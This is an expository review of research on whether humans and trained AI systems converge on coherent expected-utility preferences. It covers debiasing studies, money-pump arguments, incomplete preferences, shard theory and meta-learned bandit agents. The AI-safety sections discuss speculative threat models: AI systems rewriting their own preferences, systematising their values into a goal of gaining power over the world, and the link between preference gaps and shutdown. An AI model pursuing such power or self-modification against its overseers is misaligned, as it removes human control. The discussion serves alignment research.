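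Each student played the head of a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day, risking an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a substantial, certain loss. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures and looked inconclusive by itself. Another showed the races without failures. Only a student who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's temperature, so the team should withdraw.

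Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who hadn't. The abstract gives this as a 29 percent reduction, but 58.8 is only about 19 percent below 72.2. Most of the trained students still chose the worse option. The effect did not clearly fade with time. The share who raced was 56.8 percent among students who had played no more than 11 days earlier and 63.2 percent among those who had played six or seven weeks earlier, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

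The students picked their own sessions rather than being randomly assigned, and 22 of those in the untrained group had signed up for a session but never came. More careful students may have chosen earlier sessions. Sellier and colleagues controlled for grades, work experience and scores on a short test of reflective thinking, and the effect remained. They also compared students who played in the three days before the case with those who played in the three days after it, since these two groups should be more alike. The gap was wider, at 48.0 percent against 72.7 percent, but this comparison included only 94 students.

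It is harder to tell what the students had learned. The right answer was also the cautious one, and the game made students less confident in their decisions, so they could have chosen better only because they had become more cautious. Sellier and colleagues concluded from the students' written reasons that less one-sided testing of ideas accounted for the improvement, but a student who has decided to withdraw out of caution will also write down fewer arguments for racing.

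### Consistency over many choices

Someone without these biases might still have incoherent preferences. And a person who looks only for evidence that supports her beliefs will probably have inaccurate beliefs, but she can still maximise expected utility given those beliefs. Some of the games' lessons concern coherence, such as the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. But a researcher has to examine many of a person's choices together to find out whether they fit one utility function.

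Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with a large sample in the Netherlands (1,182 households, according to the 2011 blog post *Who is rational?*). In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue and a red account by choosing a point on a budget line that a computer drew at random. If the line ran from 100 blue tokens to 50 red ones, each red token meant giving up two blue ones, so a participant could take 40 blue and 30 red. Choi and colleagues used Afriat's index to score how close each participant's 25 choices came to maximising a single utility function.

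People's scores varied a lot within and between social groups. Someone whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. Choi and colleagues compared people with similar incomes, education and families, and the link barely changed when they also allowed for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results. They conclude that the score measures a decision-making ability that applies across domains.

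The link makes it less likely that the score measures only skill at dividing tokens. But it doesn't show that consistency makes people richer. Wealthier people may get more practice at weighing one amount of money against another, or some general mental ability may help people both choose consistently and build wealth. People can also get a perfect score while making poor choices. Someone who always put everything in the blue account would score perfectly, because she would be maximising her blue tokens, even if she sometimes took 50 blue tokens when she could have had 100 red ones.

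Findings about who chooses consistently are only weak evidence about whether people learn to do so. In a 2011 working paper on the same experiment, Choi and colleagues report higher consistency scores among people with more education. This may be because schooling teaches consistency or because consistent people stay in school longer. Younger people scored higher than older ones, which is some evidence against the idea that people become consistent just by making choices, since older people have made more of them. But age may reduce concentration, and younger generations have had different schooling, so a comparison at one moment can't rule out that individuals learn.

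There is therefore good evidence that people can learn to make fewer errors on tasks they practise with feedback, and moderate evidence that some of the improvement carries over to other problems. The evidence that people learn a consistent overall set of preferences is much weaker. List and the debiasing researchers tested particular errors, and did not measure whether their participants' choices as a whole had moved closer to maximising one utility function.

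### Is expected utility the right target?

Some psychologists doubt that such a move would be an improvement. Gerd Gigerenzer and other proponents of ecological rationality hold that many supposed biases suit the environments in which people actually make decisions. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, summarise the principle as a match between a person's strategies and the structure of the environment. They add that no learning method can be the best in every environment, because any assumption it relies on will be misleading in some of them.

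Someone buying a used car might look only at the mileage, much as the bankers in Lieder's experiment could choose to follow only the most reliable rating. This strategy, known as take-the-best, works well when one cue is much more informative than the rest, while counting the cues in favour of each car works better when they are about equally reliable. Neither strategy involves calculating expected utility.

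Choices that look inconsistent in an experiment can also make sense outside it. A doctor who says that 90 of 100 patients survive, rather than that 10 die, may be hinting that she recommends the treatment, and a patient who responds to her wording is using that information. A collector who refuses a stranger's offer to swap cards may suspect that the stranger knows something about the cards' value. The reasons for these habits disappear when an experimenter chooses the wording arbitrarily or hands out items at random, but people still follow them.

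Being consistent doesn't guarantee good results either. In the umbrella example, the chance of rain was 0.6. Suppose a walker believes it is 0.1 and the chance of a dry day is 0.9. Her beliefs are coherent, and she values leaving the umbrella at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking it at 5. She leaves it and really gets 4 on average. Another walker believes that the chance of rain is 0.6 and the chance of a dry day is 0.5, which is incoherent because the two add up to 1.1. She values taking the umbrella at 1.1 × 5 = 5.5 and leaving it at 0.5 × 10 = 5. She takes it and gets 5. Bhui and colleagues report that some studies have found coherent judgements to be more accurate, but coherence and accuracy don't always occur together.

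The usual reply is that some violations leave people worse off by their own standards. Suppose a doctor chooses treatment A for patients whose files give survival rates and treatment B for similar patients whose files give death rates. Whichever treatment is better, one group gets the worse one. The doctor can object to this because he cares about his patients, even if he doesn't care about axioms. If the wording depends only on which office printed the file, he can't defend his choices by saying that the wording hinted at which treatment was better.

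This reply doesn't apply to every violation. If people stand by their Allais choices on reflection, it is hard to name anything they wanted and failed to get. A better test than agreement with the axioms may be whether someone would want to change one of her choices after seeing them side by side.

We also can't assume that a habit suits its environment just because people have it. Bhui and colleagues distinguish "kind" environments, where feedback is complete, prompt and unambiguous, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can get stuck with a bad habit, like the learner that went back to refusing good bets after one early loss. For example, someone who studies only successful companies may copy methods that failed just as often at other companies. Bhui and colleagues also note that people make more errors in one-off written problems than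 in problems they can practise with concrete feedback. This supports Gigerenzer's side, since experiments with written problems may exaggerate how badly people decide in familiar situations. But it also suggests that some of the errors are real, because people stop making them when they can see the results.

Ecological rationality raises the worry that debiasing may teach people to distrust rules of thumb that serve them well. Against this, an article in PsyPost reports that the game helped the trained students in Paris, who were more likely to choose the best solution. But the tempting choice in that case was the wrong one, so distrusting it could only help. To find out whether the training also does harm, researchers would have to give students a second case in which the engine is safe and the team should race.

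## Does learning push a system towards coherent preferences?

There is little evidence that people learn a consistent overall set of preferences, but some AI safety researchers expect a very capable artificial learner to do so. They argue that others would exploit it as long as its preferences were incoherent, that it would rewrite itself to remove inconsistencies, or that it would simplify its values when it reflected on them. Critics reply that reward teaches a system values for particular situations, and that the system need never combine those values into one scale.

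### Exploitation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested the argument from exploitation in 2008, and the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a simple version, noting that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced:

1. If an agent violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, somebody can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that leaves it with a sure loss.
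2. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI systems competent. A system that accepts such trades is less competent, so advanced systems won't accept them.
3. Advanced systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and so will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

Bales rejects both premises. The first premise fails for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. The closest case is an agent that regards some outcome as so bad that it will pay a penny to remove any risk of it, whether the risk is 10 percent or one in a trillion. Bales's example is a system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. Such an agent hasn't suffered a sure loss, though its choice may look foolish, because it gets something for its penny. This gap weakens the argument only to a limited extent, since theorists have models of agents that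 violate continuity. In one kind, the agent has a second utility function, used only to break ties in the first.

The second premise has bigger problems. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they decide by majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so in principle somebody could money-pump it. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still vote. Presumably the danger is small in practice, or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

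Immunity to money pumps helps an agent only if somebody would otherwise use one against it. That person has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. A perfectly coherent agent can still lose to a fraudster, a bully or an investor who knows more about the stock market. Developers who want to protect a system from losses may therefore do better to teach it finance than to look for cycles in its preferences.

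Consistency also takes computation. An agent that described the world with 40 yes-or-no facts and went through every combination would have to consider about a trillion states (2⁴⁰) to evaluate one act. Cruder descriptions and approximations take much less computation, but they allow inconsistencies. Bales also mentions research suggesting that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than people do. Perhaps people have finer-grained preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. If so, making a system more intelligent won't necessarily make it more coherent.

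An agent with inconsistent preferences can also lose money without anyone exploiting it. Someone who prefers the city to the suburbs, the suburbs to the country and the country to the city may pay for one move after another as houses come up for sale. But such accidents create pressure to remove only the inconsistencies that come up in ordinary life, while an adversary could look for any of them.

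Bales draws a weaker conclusion than the original. He thinks the risk of exploitation will push AI systems closer to coherence, especially in situations that they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious danger. Such a system would be an approximate utility maximiser over a limited range of situations, but we can't infer from the argument how wide that range would be.

### Gaps in preferences

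A system may be able to avoid sure losses without having complete preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that none of the theorems AI safety researchers cite supports their frequent claim that agents who can't be represented as expected utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is one that is worse than some other available strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't cover what happens to agents that violate its axioms.

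Jane, the electrician, has no view on whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut, and this can leave her worse off. She prefers a singing job with a $100 bonus (A+) to the same job without the bonus (A), but has no preference between either of them and a job as an astronaut (B). Suppose she has a contract for A+ and a recruiter offers to swap it for B. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer either. If he then offers to swap B for A, she may accept again and end up with A, when she could have kept A+.

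This money pump is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences, because Jane could refuse either trade, while an agent with cyclic preferences wants to make each one. The philosophy paper *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* also treats the money-pump argument for transitivity as more serious than the one for completeness.

Jane can protect herself by never choosing an option that she ranks below something she has already turned down. After she gives up A+ for B, the recruiter offers her A. She ranks A below A+, which she has already turned down, so she refuses and keeps B. By her own standards she has lost nothing, because she doesn't think B is worse than A+. Thornley points out that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Jane, for example, can refuse A because she doesn't prefer it to B.

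John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier described another way for an agent without a single utility function to avoid exploitation. The agent acts as a committee of "subagents" that accepts a trade only if no member objects. Suppose one member of Jane's committee likes A+ best, then A, then B, and the other likes B best, then A+, then A. The committee will swap A for A+, but it won't swap A+ for B, because the first member objects, or B for either singing job, because the second does. It therefore can't be exploited. But the job it ends up with depends on the one it started with, and no fixed ranking of the jobs can account for that.

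Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that agents with incomplete preferences play dominated strategies after all. A committee can indeed lose by refusing too many trades. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades a two-member committee is offered. One gives the first member 10 and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. The member who would lose objects, so the committee refuses whichever trade it is offered and both members get 0. If it always accepted, each member would get 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 on average.

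In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen presents theorems meant to show that Wentworth and Lorell are wrong. He thinks they assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and leaves its default option only for something it prefers. An agent that compares whole plans before the toss can see that accepting either trade is better for both members. It can adopt that plan without deciding how to weigh one member's gains against the other's.

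A commenter under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the problem to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it may behave just as if it had ranked everything. Similarly, someone who watched Jane swap A+ for B and then refuse A could say she values B most. Another commenter, on *There are no coherence theorems*, called completeness quite reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system without it.

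Bales and Thornley disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Bales wants to predict behaviour, and he suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences works for that purpose. Thornley wants to know how a system actually decides, which matters in practice because his proposal for building AI systems that let people shut them down relies on gaps in the systems' preferences.

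The distinction matters for learning because reward depends on what a system does. If complete preferences and Jane's policy lead to the same choices, reward can't favour one over the other. Which one the system acquires then depends on which is easier to learn. Jane's policy requires her to remember what she has turned down, while a complete ranking requires her to settle comparisons she may never face.

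### Caring how things are done

Knowing that a system has coherent preferences is of little use unless we know what they are about. Bales agrees with Shah that any behaviour fits some utility function, so he thinks we can draw predictions from the argument from exploitation only if we have other reasons to expect certain kinds of utility function.

Yudkowsky described a restaurant customer who pays a cent each time he swaps one pizza for another, going round in a circle. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, points out that calling this self-defeating assumes the customer cares about which pizza he ends up with. If he instead enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he is paying a few cents for entertainment. We could test this explanation by offering the same swaps from a trolley beside his table. If he stops paying, he probably did care about the running.

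Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from other kinds. Someone with a preference over future states judges a course of action by how the world will be when it is finished, or long afterwards. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. For example, a machine that wanted people to end up in control of the world would have a preference over a future state, and could satisfy it by taking power now and handing it back in a century. If it wanted people to remain in control, it would fail as soon as it took power.

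People have preferences about both outcomes and their own actions. Suppose a car dealer has a 60 percent chance of selling a car if she is honest about its faults and an 80 percent chance if she lies. She assigns a utility of 10 to a sale and −5 to telling a lie. The expected utility of honesty is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and that of lying is 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3, so she is honest. She maximises expected utility and nobody can money-pump her, even though she sells fewer cars than she would by lying.

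A brain-like learner could easily acquire preferences like hers. In Byrnes's model a plan is a thought, and a plan to lie to a customer includes the thought of lying. If lying has led to trouble or shame, that thought will lower the plan's value, even when the learner expects not to be caught.

The argument from exploitation gives such a learner no reason to stop caring about honesty, but competition might. If the dealership promotes whoever sells the most cars, the people at the top may be those who don't mind lying. Byrnes similarly accepts that an AI system that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about people remaining in control. He also sees very good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who think we can build an artificial general intelligence without such preferences.

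Byrnes suggests building an AI that scores each plan both for its results and for whether people remain in control, then combines the scores. A commenter on his post criticised this as far too abstract and wanted to see it written out as mathematics for a simple environment. Byrnes considers how such a system should behave in strange situations, where a concept like "in control" breaks down, to be an important, hard and open question. But his more basic claim, that an agent can care about both results and methods, doesn't depend on this proposal, because people already care about both.

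### What reward reinforces

Proponents of shard theory, a view of how trained agents acquire their values, start from the learning process itself rather than from outside pressure by exploiters and competitors. They hold that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, in similar situations, rather than installing a goal in the system. They think the result is a collection of "shards", learned motivations that influence decisions in some contexts but not others.

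Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts a sweet wrapper in a park bin. Training might teach it to approach shiny things on grass and to keep away from the pond. Neither tendency refers to a clean park, although together they produce one. In a kitchen, the robot might throw away newly bought wrapped sweets, or do nothing because there is no grass.

The temporal-difference rule shows why a learner could end up like this. When a reward arrives, the learner adjusts the value of the thoughts that led to it and leaves the values of most other thoughts unchanged. The learner in the treatment example could therefore keep one value for "90 saved" and another for "10 lost" for as long as the two thoughts never came up together. If they often came up together, and the contradiction reduced its reward, further training would tend to make the two values consistent. Shard theory therefore allows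 for training to produce coherence, but only between the values of thoughts that come up together.

Some sceptics go further and conjecture that training for general capability doesn't lead to utility maximisation, and that the only way to get a generally capable maximiser may be to design one explicitly. They point out that evolution produced people, who are generally intelligent but aren't expected utility maximisers. In their view, the same is true of today's most capable trained systems, though researchers can measure how closely language models approach coherence. They add that nobody knows how to design capable systems for complicated environments by hand. If they are right, and Millidge is also right that programmers can't write down a complex goal, then neither training nor programming could give us a capable maximiser of such a goal.

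The conjecture is more convincing for strict maximisers than for approximate ones. A system that learns to calculate the expected values of bets is already a maximiser over a narrow range, though nobody designed it to be one. People are only one example, and evolution had no particular reason to make them consistent about lotteries.

One reply to the conjecture is that it conflates the first system barely capable enough to count as generally intelligent with a much more capable system that can read and change its own code. We can learn something about the earlier system from people and current neural networks, but little about the self-modifying one, because people can't edit their own brains.

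### Systems that can rewrite themselves

Omohundro and other early writers thought that AI systems would make their preferences coherent by modifying themselves. An AI system consists of code, so it can change itself more easily than a person can. If it knows that its preferences expose it to losses, it has a reason to change them. These writers expected it to keep doing so until nobody could exploit it. Bales is unsure whether we should expect this.

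He describes a drawback of such repairs that is easy to overlook. The academic in *Money-Pump Arguments* has preferences among three professorships that form a cycle. If she could edit her preferences, she would have to give up one of them to break the cycle. If she gave up her preference for the assistant professorship over the full one, her edited self would pay to exchange the assistant professorship for the full one. But she now prefers the assistant professorship, so she would be creating someone who pays to make things worse by her current preferences. The same problem arises whichever preference she gives up.

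Bales considers an AI that trains its successor, and his argument assumes that the AI cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about. The argument shows that repairs have a downside, but not that they are never worthwhile. The dean takes $60 from the academic every time he leads her round the cycle. If she expects him to come back every year, she may well prefer to give up one of her preferences.

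The learner with two values for the same treatment doesn't face this disadvantage. Once it learns that "90 saved" and "10 lost" describe one outcome, it has no reason to keep valuing them differently. Self-modification is therefore more likely to remove inconsistencies that a system regards as mistakes than preferences it still holds after comparing them. A system whose preferences merely have gaps could leave the gaps unfilled and adopt Jane's policy.

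A system that can rewrite itself can also use that ability to protect what it cares about. Byrnes argues that an AI that wants people to remain in control would score a plan to delete that preference very low, though he admits that it could still delete it by accident. If his argument is right, self-modification needn't turn a system that cares about methods into one that cares only about results.

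### Simplifying one's values

A system might also reinterpret its values by thinking about them. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. They may then value honesty only when it promotes welfare.

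Ngo argues that an agent's early values leave many cases undecided, such as what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness, or what counts as a lie. Agents want their values to give clear answers over a wide range of situations, and most also value simplicity. A highly capable mind will probably be able to notice and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense. It will therefore tend to replace a collection of values with fewer, broader ones. This process competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve one's existing values and goals.

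He worries that an AI that learned in training to value curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these into a goal of gaining power over the world. But one that learned obedience and human morality might systematise them into a goal of doing what people would want under ideal conditions.

Some of this could happen during training, without any reflection. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency by penalising complexity. However, networks learn in many small steps, which favours keeping old values. The tendency towards simplicity can also make values narrower. Ngo imagines an AI that values acquiring resources and is then trained further where money is the only resource. Its value might narrow to acquiring money, which would earn just as much reward.

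Ngo calls the idea very speculative. When he wrote, he knew of no AI system that had systematised even its beliefs in this high-level way. He notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their taste in food. He expects AI systems to simplify less than people do, because brains have tighter limits on size and data.

A critic commenting on Ngo's post asked why a mind would simplify its values. The critic argued that if an agent cares about X, Y and Z, and discovers that a simpler value W would generate all three, it has no reason to start caring about W instead. It might use W as a shortcut, but it would keep checking that the shortcut still served X, Y and Z. W would replace them only if the agent's desire for simplicity outweighed them. Ngo replied that the discovery changes the old values. He compared this to the way Darwin changed people's vague idea that organisms suited their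 environments, by making them understand that it had never been well defined.

Another commenter asked why conflicts between values need a solution, since a system could follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people often do. This would always produce a decision, but whether it would also produce coherent preferences depends on the details.

Suppose an agent has two values whose strengths are fixed and measured on the same scale. When it compares two options, it follows the value that differs more between them. If honesty favours the first option by 3 and kindness favours the second by 2, the agent chooses the first, which is also ahead by 3 − 2 = 1 in total. With two values, following the one with the larger difference always gives the same answer as adding them up, so the agent maximises the sum of its values without calculating it.

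With three values this no longer holds. Suppose a friend asks the agent for an opinion on his bad novel, and the agent considers three replies.

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Loyalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Options A and B differ most in honesty, so an agent that decides by the largest difference picks A. B and C differ most in kindness, so it picks B. C and A differ most in loyalty, so it picks C. Its preferences form a cycle even though each value is stable. Real feelings also change with mood and wording, which creates inconsistencies even between two values.

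The commenter's suggestion is therefore workable but can lead to incoherence. An agent that never noticed the cycle, or never lost anything by it, would have no reason to change. An agent that did want to fix it could do so without simplifying its values, either by adding them up or by learning exceptions, such as "with close friends, loyalty comes first". Another commenter compared this with chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and full of exceptions as the players improve. Values that grew this way could become both more consistent and more complicated, which is compatible with maximising expected utility.

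### Which pressures act when

During training, the main pressure towards coherence is lost reward, so it affects only contradictions that come up and reduce reward. Suppose a learner can avoid a contradiction by checking every decision, and the effort of each check is equivalent to losing 5 units of reward. If the contradiction arises in one decision out of 50 and loses 100 units each time, the average loss is 2 units per decision, and training will favour not checking. Neural networks also tend to learn simple solutions, but a simple habit such as following the strongest feeling may be incoherent.

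If a trader discovers the contradiction and brings it up in every decision, the average loss rises from 2 to 100, and checking becomes well worth 5. Exploitation pushes the system towards coherence only while the system is still learning or can foresee the trader's plan. If learning has stopped, the trader can keep taking 100 until a developer notices. An exploiter also has no effect on inconsistencies he can't profit from, such as a person's conflicting opinions about a treatment that nobody is selling.

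Self-repair and the deliberate simplification of values happen only when a system reflects. The system must be able to represent its own preferences, notice that they conflict and regard the conflict as a problem. In a brain-like system, the habit of reflecting would depend on learning or on an innate drive. A system that has learned to reflect could become consistent about situations it has never met, which lost reward alone can't ensure. Reflection could also change what the system wants.

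## Can neural networks be trained into near-optimal decision-makers?

Lost reward is the easiest to test of the possible pressures towards coherence. Researchers can pick a small gambling game in which only points matter, calculate the best policy, and train a neural network on the score alone. If the network then plays as well as the best policy, it has learned to be rational. Otherwise, its regret measures how far its score falls short.

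### A game with two pulls

Suppose a player has two pulls on a slot machine with two arms. The known arm pays 1 point with probability 0.5. The unknown arm also pays 1 point, but the casino picked its probability at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Researchers call such games bandit problems, after the slang name for slot machines.

A player who pulls the known arm twice expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point. Trying the unknown arm first is better:

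1. The first pull is worth 0.5 on average.
2. If it pays, which happens half the time, the arm is probably a good one. The chance that it pays again is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2) = 2/3. This beats 0.5, so the player stays.
3. If it doesn't pay, the same rule gives 1/3, so the player switches to the known arm and expects 0.5.

The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.083. The extra 0.083 comes from what the player learns on the first pull.

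This information can be worth a small loss on the first pull. If the known arm pays with probability *k* (between 1/3 and 2/3), trying the unknown arm first gives an expected total of 0.5 + 1/3 + k/2, while pulling the known arm twice gives 2k. Starting with the unknown arm is better when *k* is below 5/9, or about 0.556. At *k* = 0.55, the player gives up 0.05 on the first pull but still comes out ahead on average. The Gittins index extends this idea to longer games by giving each arm a score similar to the 5/9 in this example, and researchers use it as the benchmark for optimal play.

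A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest average score available to a player who knows only how the casino picks its machines. A player who also knew the unknown arm's probability would do better. Half the time they would choose the known arm, which pays 0.5 on average, and half the time the unknown arm, which would then pay 0.75 on average, so they would average 2 × 0.625 = 1.25 over two pulls. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who has to brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is. The braking makes the first laps slower, but it is part of the best policy for someone who doesn't know the track.

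### Learning with frozen weights

Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. The version relevant here uses a network with memory. Such a network has weights, which are the strengths of its connections, and activations, which change at every step and carry information to the next.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained networks of this kind on one game after another, each with new odds. After every pull, the network received its last action and the reward as inputs. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to raise the total score. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new games. It still had to find out which arm was better, but with its weights frozen, it could only store what it learned during a game in its activations.

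To see why this should lead towards the Bayes-optimal policy, suppose training includes 600 of the two-pull games. The unknown arm pays on the first pull in about 300 of them. It would pay again in about 200 of those 300, whereas the known arm would pay in only 150, so staying after a win earns more. The unknown arm would pay on the second pull in only about 100 of the other 300, so switching after a loss earns more. Nobody has to program the rule (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), because the frequencies in the training games already follow it.

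Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) generalised this argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. For prediction, they showed that the strategy with the lowest average error over all the training tasks is the Bayesian one. It weights each hypothesis by its frequency in training, then updates the weights as evidence arrives. Training can only approximate this strategy, since it uses a finite sample of tasks. The argument also assumes that any new task comes from the same class as the training tasks.

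Whoever designs the training therefore also chooses the network's starting beliefs. Ortega and colleagues illustrate how much those beliefs matter with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people expect 5 next, but the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives the same first four numbers and then 29. A network trained mainly on sequences from such formulas could reasonably predict 29.

Some of the same researchers proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning, works in a similar way. They suggested that dopamine slowly trains the connections in this region, and that the region's activity then does the fast learning. If so, people too would have both a built-in learning procedure and one that is itself learned.

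### How close did the networks come?

In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, both arms had unknown probabilities and each game lasted 100 pulls. After 20,000 training games, the researchers tested the frozen networks on 300 new games. The networks had lower regret than two standard algorithms for such games, but higher regret than the Gittins index. One of those algorithms was Thompson sampling, the random-draw method that Lieder and Griffiths's learner uses to choose a strategy. The result is an average over the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, so it shows what training can achieve but not how well it usually works. Networks that didn't receive the reward as an input scored no better than chance.

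A harder game had eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that paid 5 (0.2 meant the second arm, for example). Pulling the eleventh arm first yields only 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random pull among the others, but the player can then pull the best arm four times, for an expected total of 20.55. A player who searched for the best arm without this information would expect 11. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then pull the arm it identified.

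Other networks learned to adjust how fast they learned. In one set of games, the odds changed during play, quickly in some games and slowly in others. The network had only the rewards to tell it which kind of game it was playing. A learner with a fixed learning rate, like the one that gave up on good bets after a few losses, has to compromise between the two kinds. The network's choices fitted a higher learning rate when the odds changed quickly, and it had lower regret than a learner with the best fixed rate.

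Another game tested whether a network could choose as if it planned with a model of the game. The player first chose between action 1, which led to room A three quarters of the time and room B otherwise, and action 2, which had the reverse odds. Suppose the player takes action 2, lands in room A by chance and wins a point. A player that only repeats rewarded actions will take action 2 again, while a planner will switch to action 1 because it is more likely to lead to room A. The trained network switched. Wang and colleagues note that this pattern has other explanations. For example, the network could have learned the fixed rule "after a win in room A, take action 1", since the odds of reaching each room never changed.

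Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with the optimal policy on 14 tasks. Ten were prediction tasks, and only the other four, which were two-armed bandit games, involved decisions. Every episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten networks on each task and tested them on 500 episodes. The networks' predictions and scores were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. They came closer to it than the networks in Wang's first experiment, possibly because they were larger, had trained for longer and played shorter games.

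The tasks had to be small because researchers can compute the optimal policy only for small or specially structured problems. The player has to plan for both what might happen and what it might come to believe. With up to 20 pulls, there are 10,626 possible records of wins and losses for two arms and about 514 billion for eleven. Shortcuts like the Gittins index work only in special cases, and *VariBASed* (2026), which approximates the optimal policy with neural networks, describes exact computation as intractable for most interesting problems. Meta-learning may still give good policies for larger problems, but nobody can check how close they are to optimal.

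### Matching scores and matching computations

A network could play the two-pull game perfectly by following the rule "start with the unknown arm, stay after a win, switch after a loss". Like the walker's rule for umbrellas, this rule uses no expected utilities and fails when the situation changes. If the known arm won with probability 0.7, the rule would score about 1.18 points on average, compared with 1.4 for pulling the known arm twice.

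Mikulik and colleagues therefore also examined the networks' internal states. In a bandit game where each arm either gives a reward or doesn't, an optimal player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each arm. The researchers trained one network to translate the original network's activations into this record, and another to translate the record into activations. They then checked whether the translated states led to equally good choices or predictions.

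Translating from the network to the optimal player worked very well. The reverse was less accurate, probably because the networks kept information they didn't need. In a coin-prediction task, for example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal player the same record of two heads and one tail. A network may also keep the order, in which case several network states correspond to the same record.

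The successful translation is limited evidence by itself, because in the bandit games the researchers could often recover the record about as well from untrained networks. A large random network ends up in a different state for every history. The stronger evidence is that the translated states also produced the right choices after training. Even this concerns only what the network stores about the arms, and the network could choose an arm directly from that information without representing the utility of anything.

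*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, including the tiger problem. In this problem, a player chooses between two doors, gaining 10 for opening the one with a treasure behind it and losing 100 for opening the one with a tiger. The player can also listen before choosing, which loses 1 each time. If listening gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, then after one sound the safer-looking door is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. After two sounds that agree, that door is safe with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94 and worth about 3.5, so a good player listens more than once.

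The researchers compared standard networks, which learned only from reward, with networks that had an extra part trained to predict the next observation and reward. They took this idea from theories that the brain constantly predicts its inputs. Both kinds came close to the optimal score on most tasks, but the internal states of the predictive networks were consistently closer to those of the optimal player.

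The standard networks also scored worse on the two hardest tasks. One was a tiger problem in which the tiger could move and listening was unreliable. The other was the game with the informative eleventh arm. The standard networks learned to pull that arm first but then didn't use the information consistently, although Wang's network had mastered almost the same game. This may be because Wang and colleagues had given each possible reward its own input, which made it easy to distinguish a reward of 0.2 from one of 0.3, while Kuo and colleagues had not. A learner may fail to become a near-optimal decision-maker only because the useful information arrives in a form that is hard to use.

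### Unfamiliar games

Small changes from the training conditions often caused little trouble. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on 20-step episodes and found that they also worked on 30-step episodes. Larger changes had mixed results.

Wang and colleagues trained some networks on games where the two arms' payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a loss on one arm was evidence in favour of the other. These networks did better on such games than networks trained on unrelated arms, but worse when the arms were unrelated. Unrelated arms can both be bad, so a loss on one is no reason to expect a win on the other.

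Networks trained on arms that gave a reward 25 and 75 percent of the time also did well when the probabilities were 40 and 60 percent, where the better arm is harder to find. They sometimes did slightly better than networks trained on those harder games. Networks trained only on the harder games did relatively poorly on the other games. Practising clear-cut cases first may therefore help a learner, as it did with the children who were learning to add.

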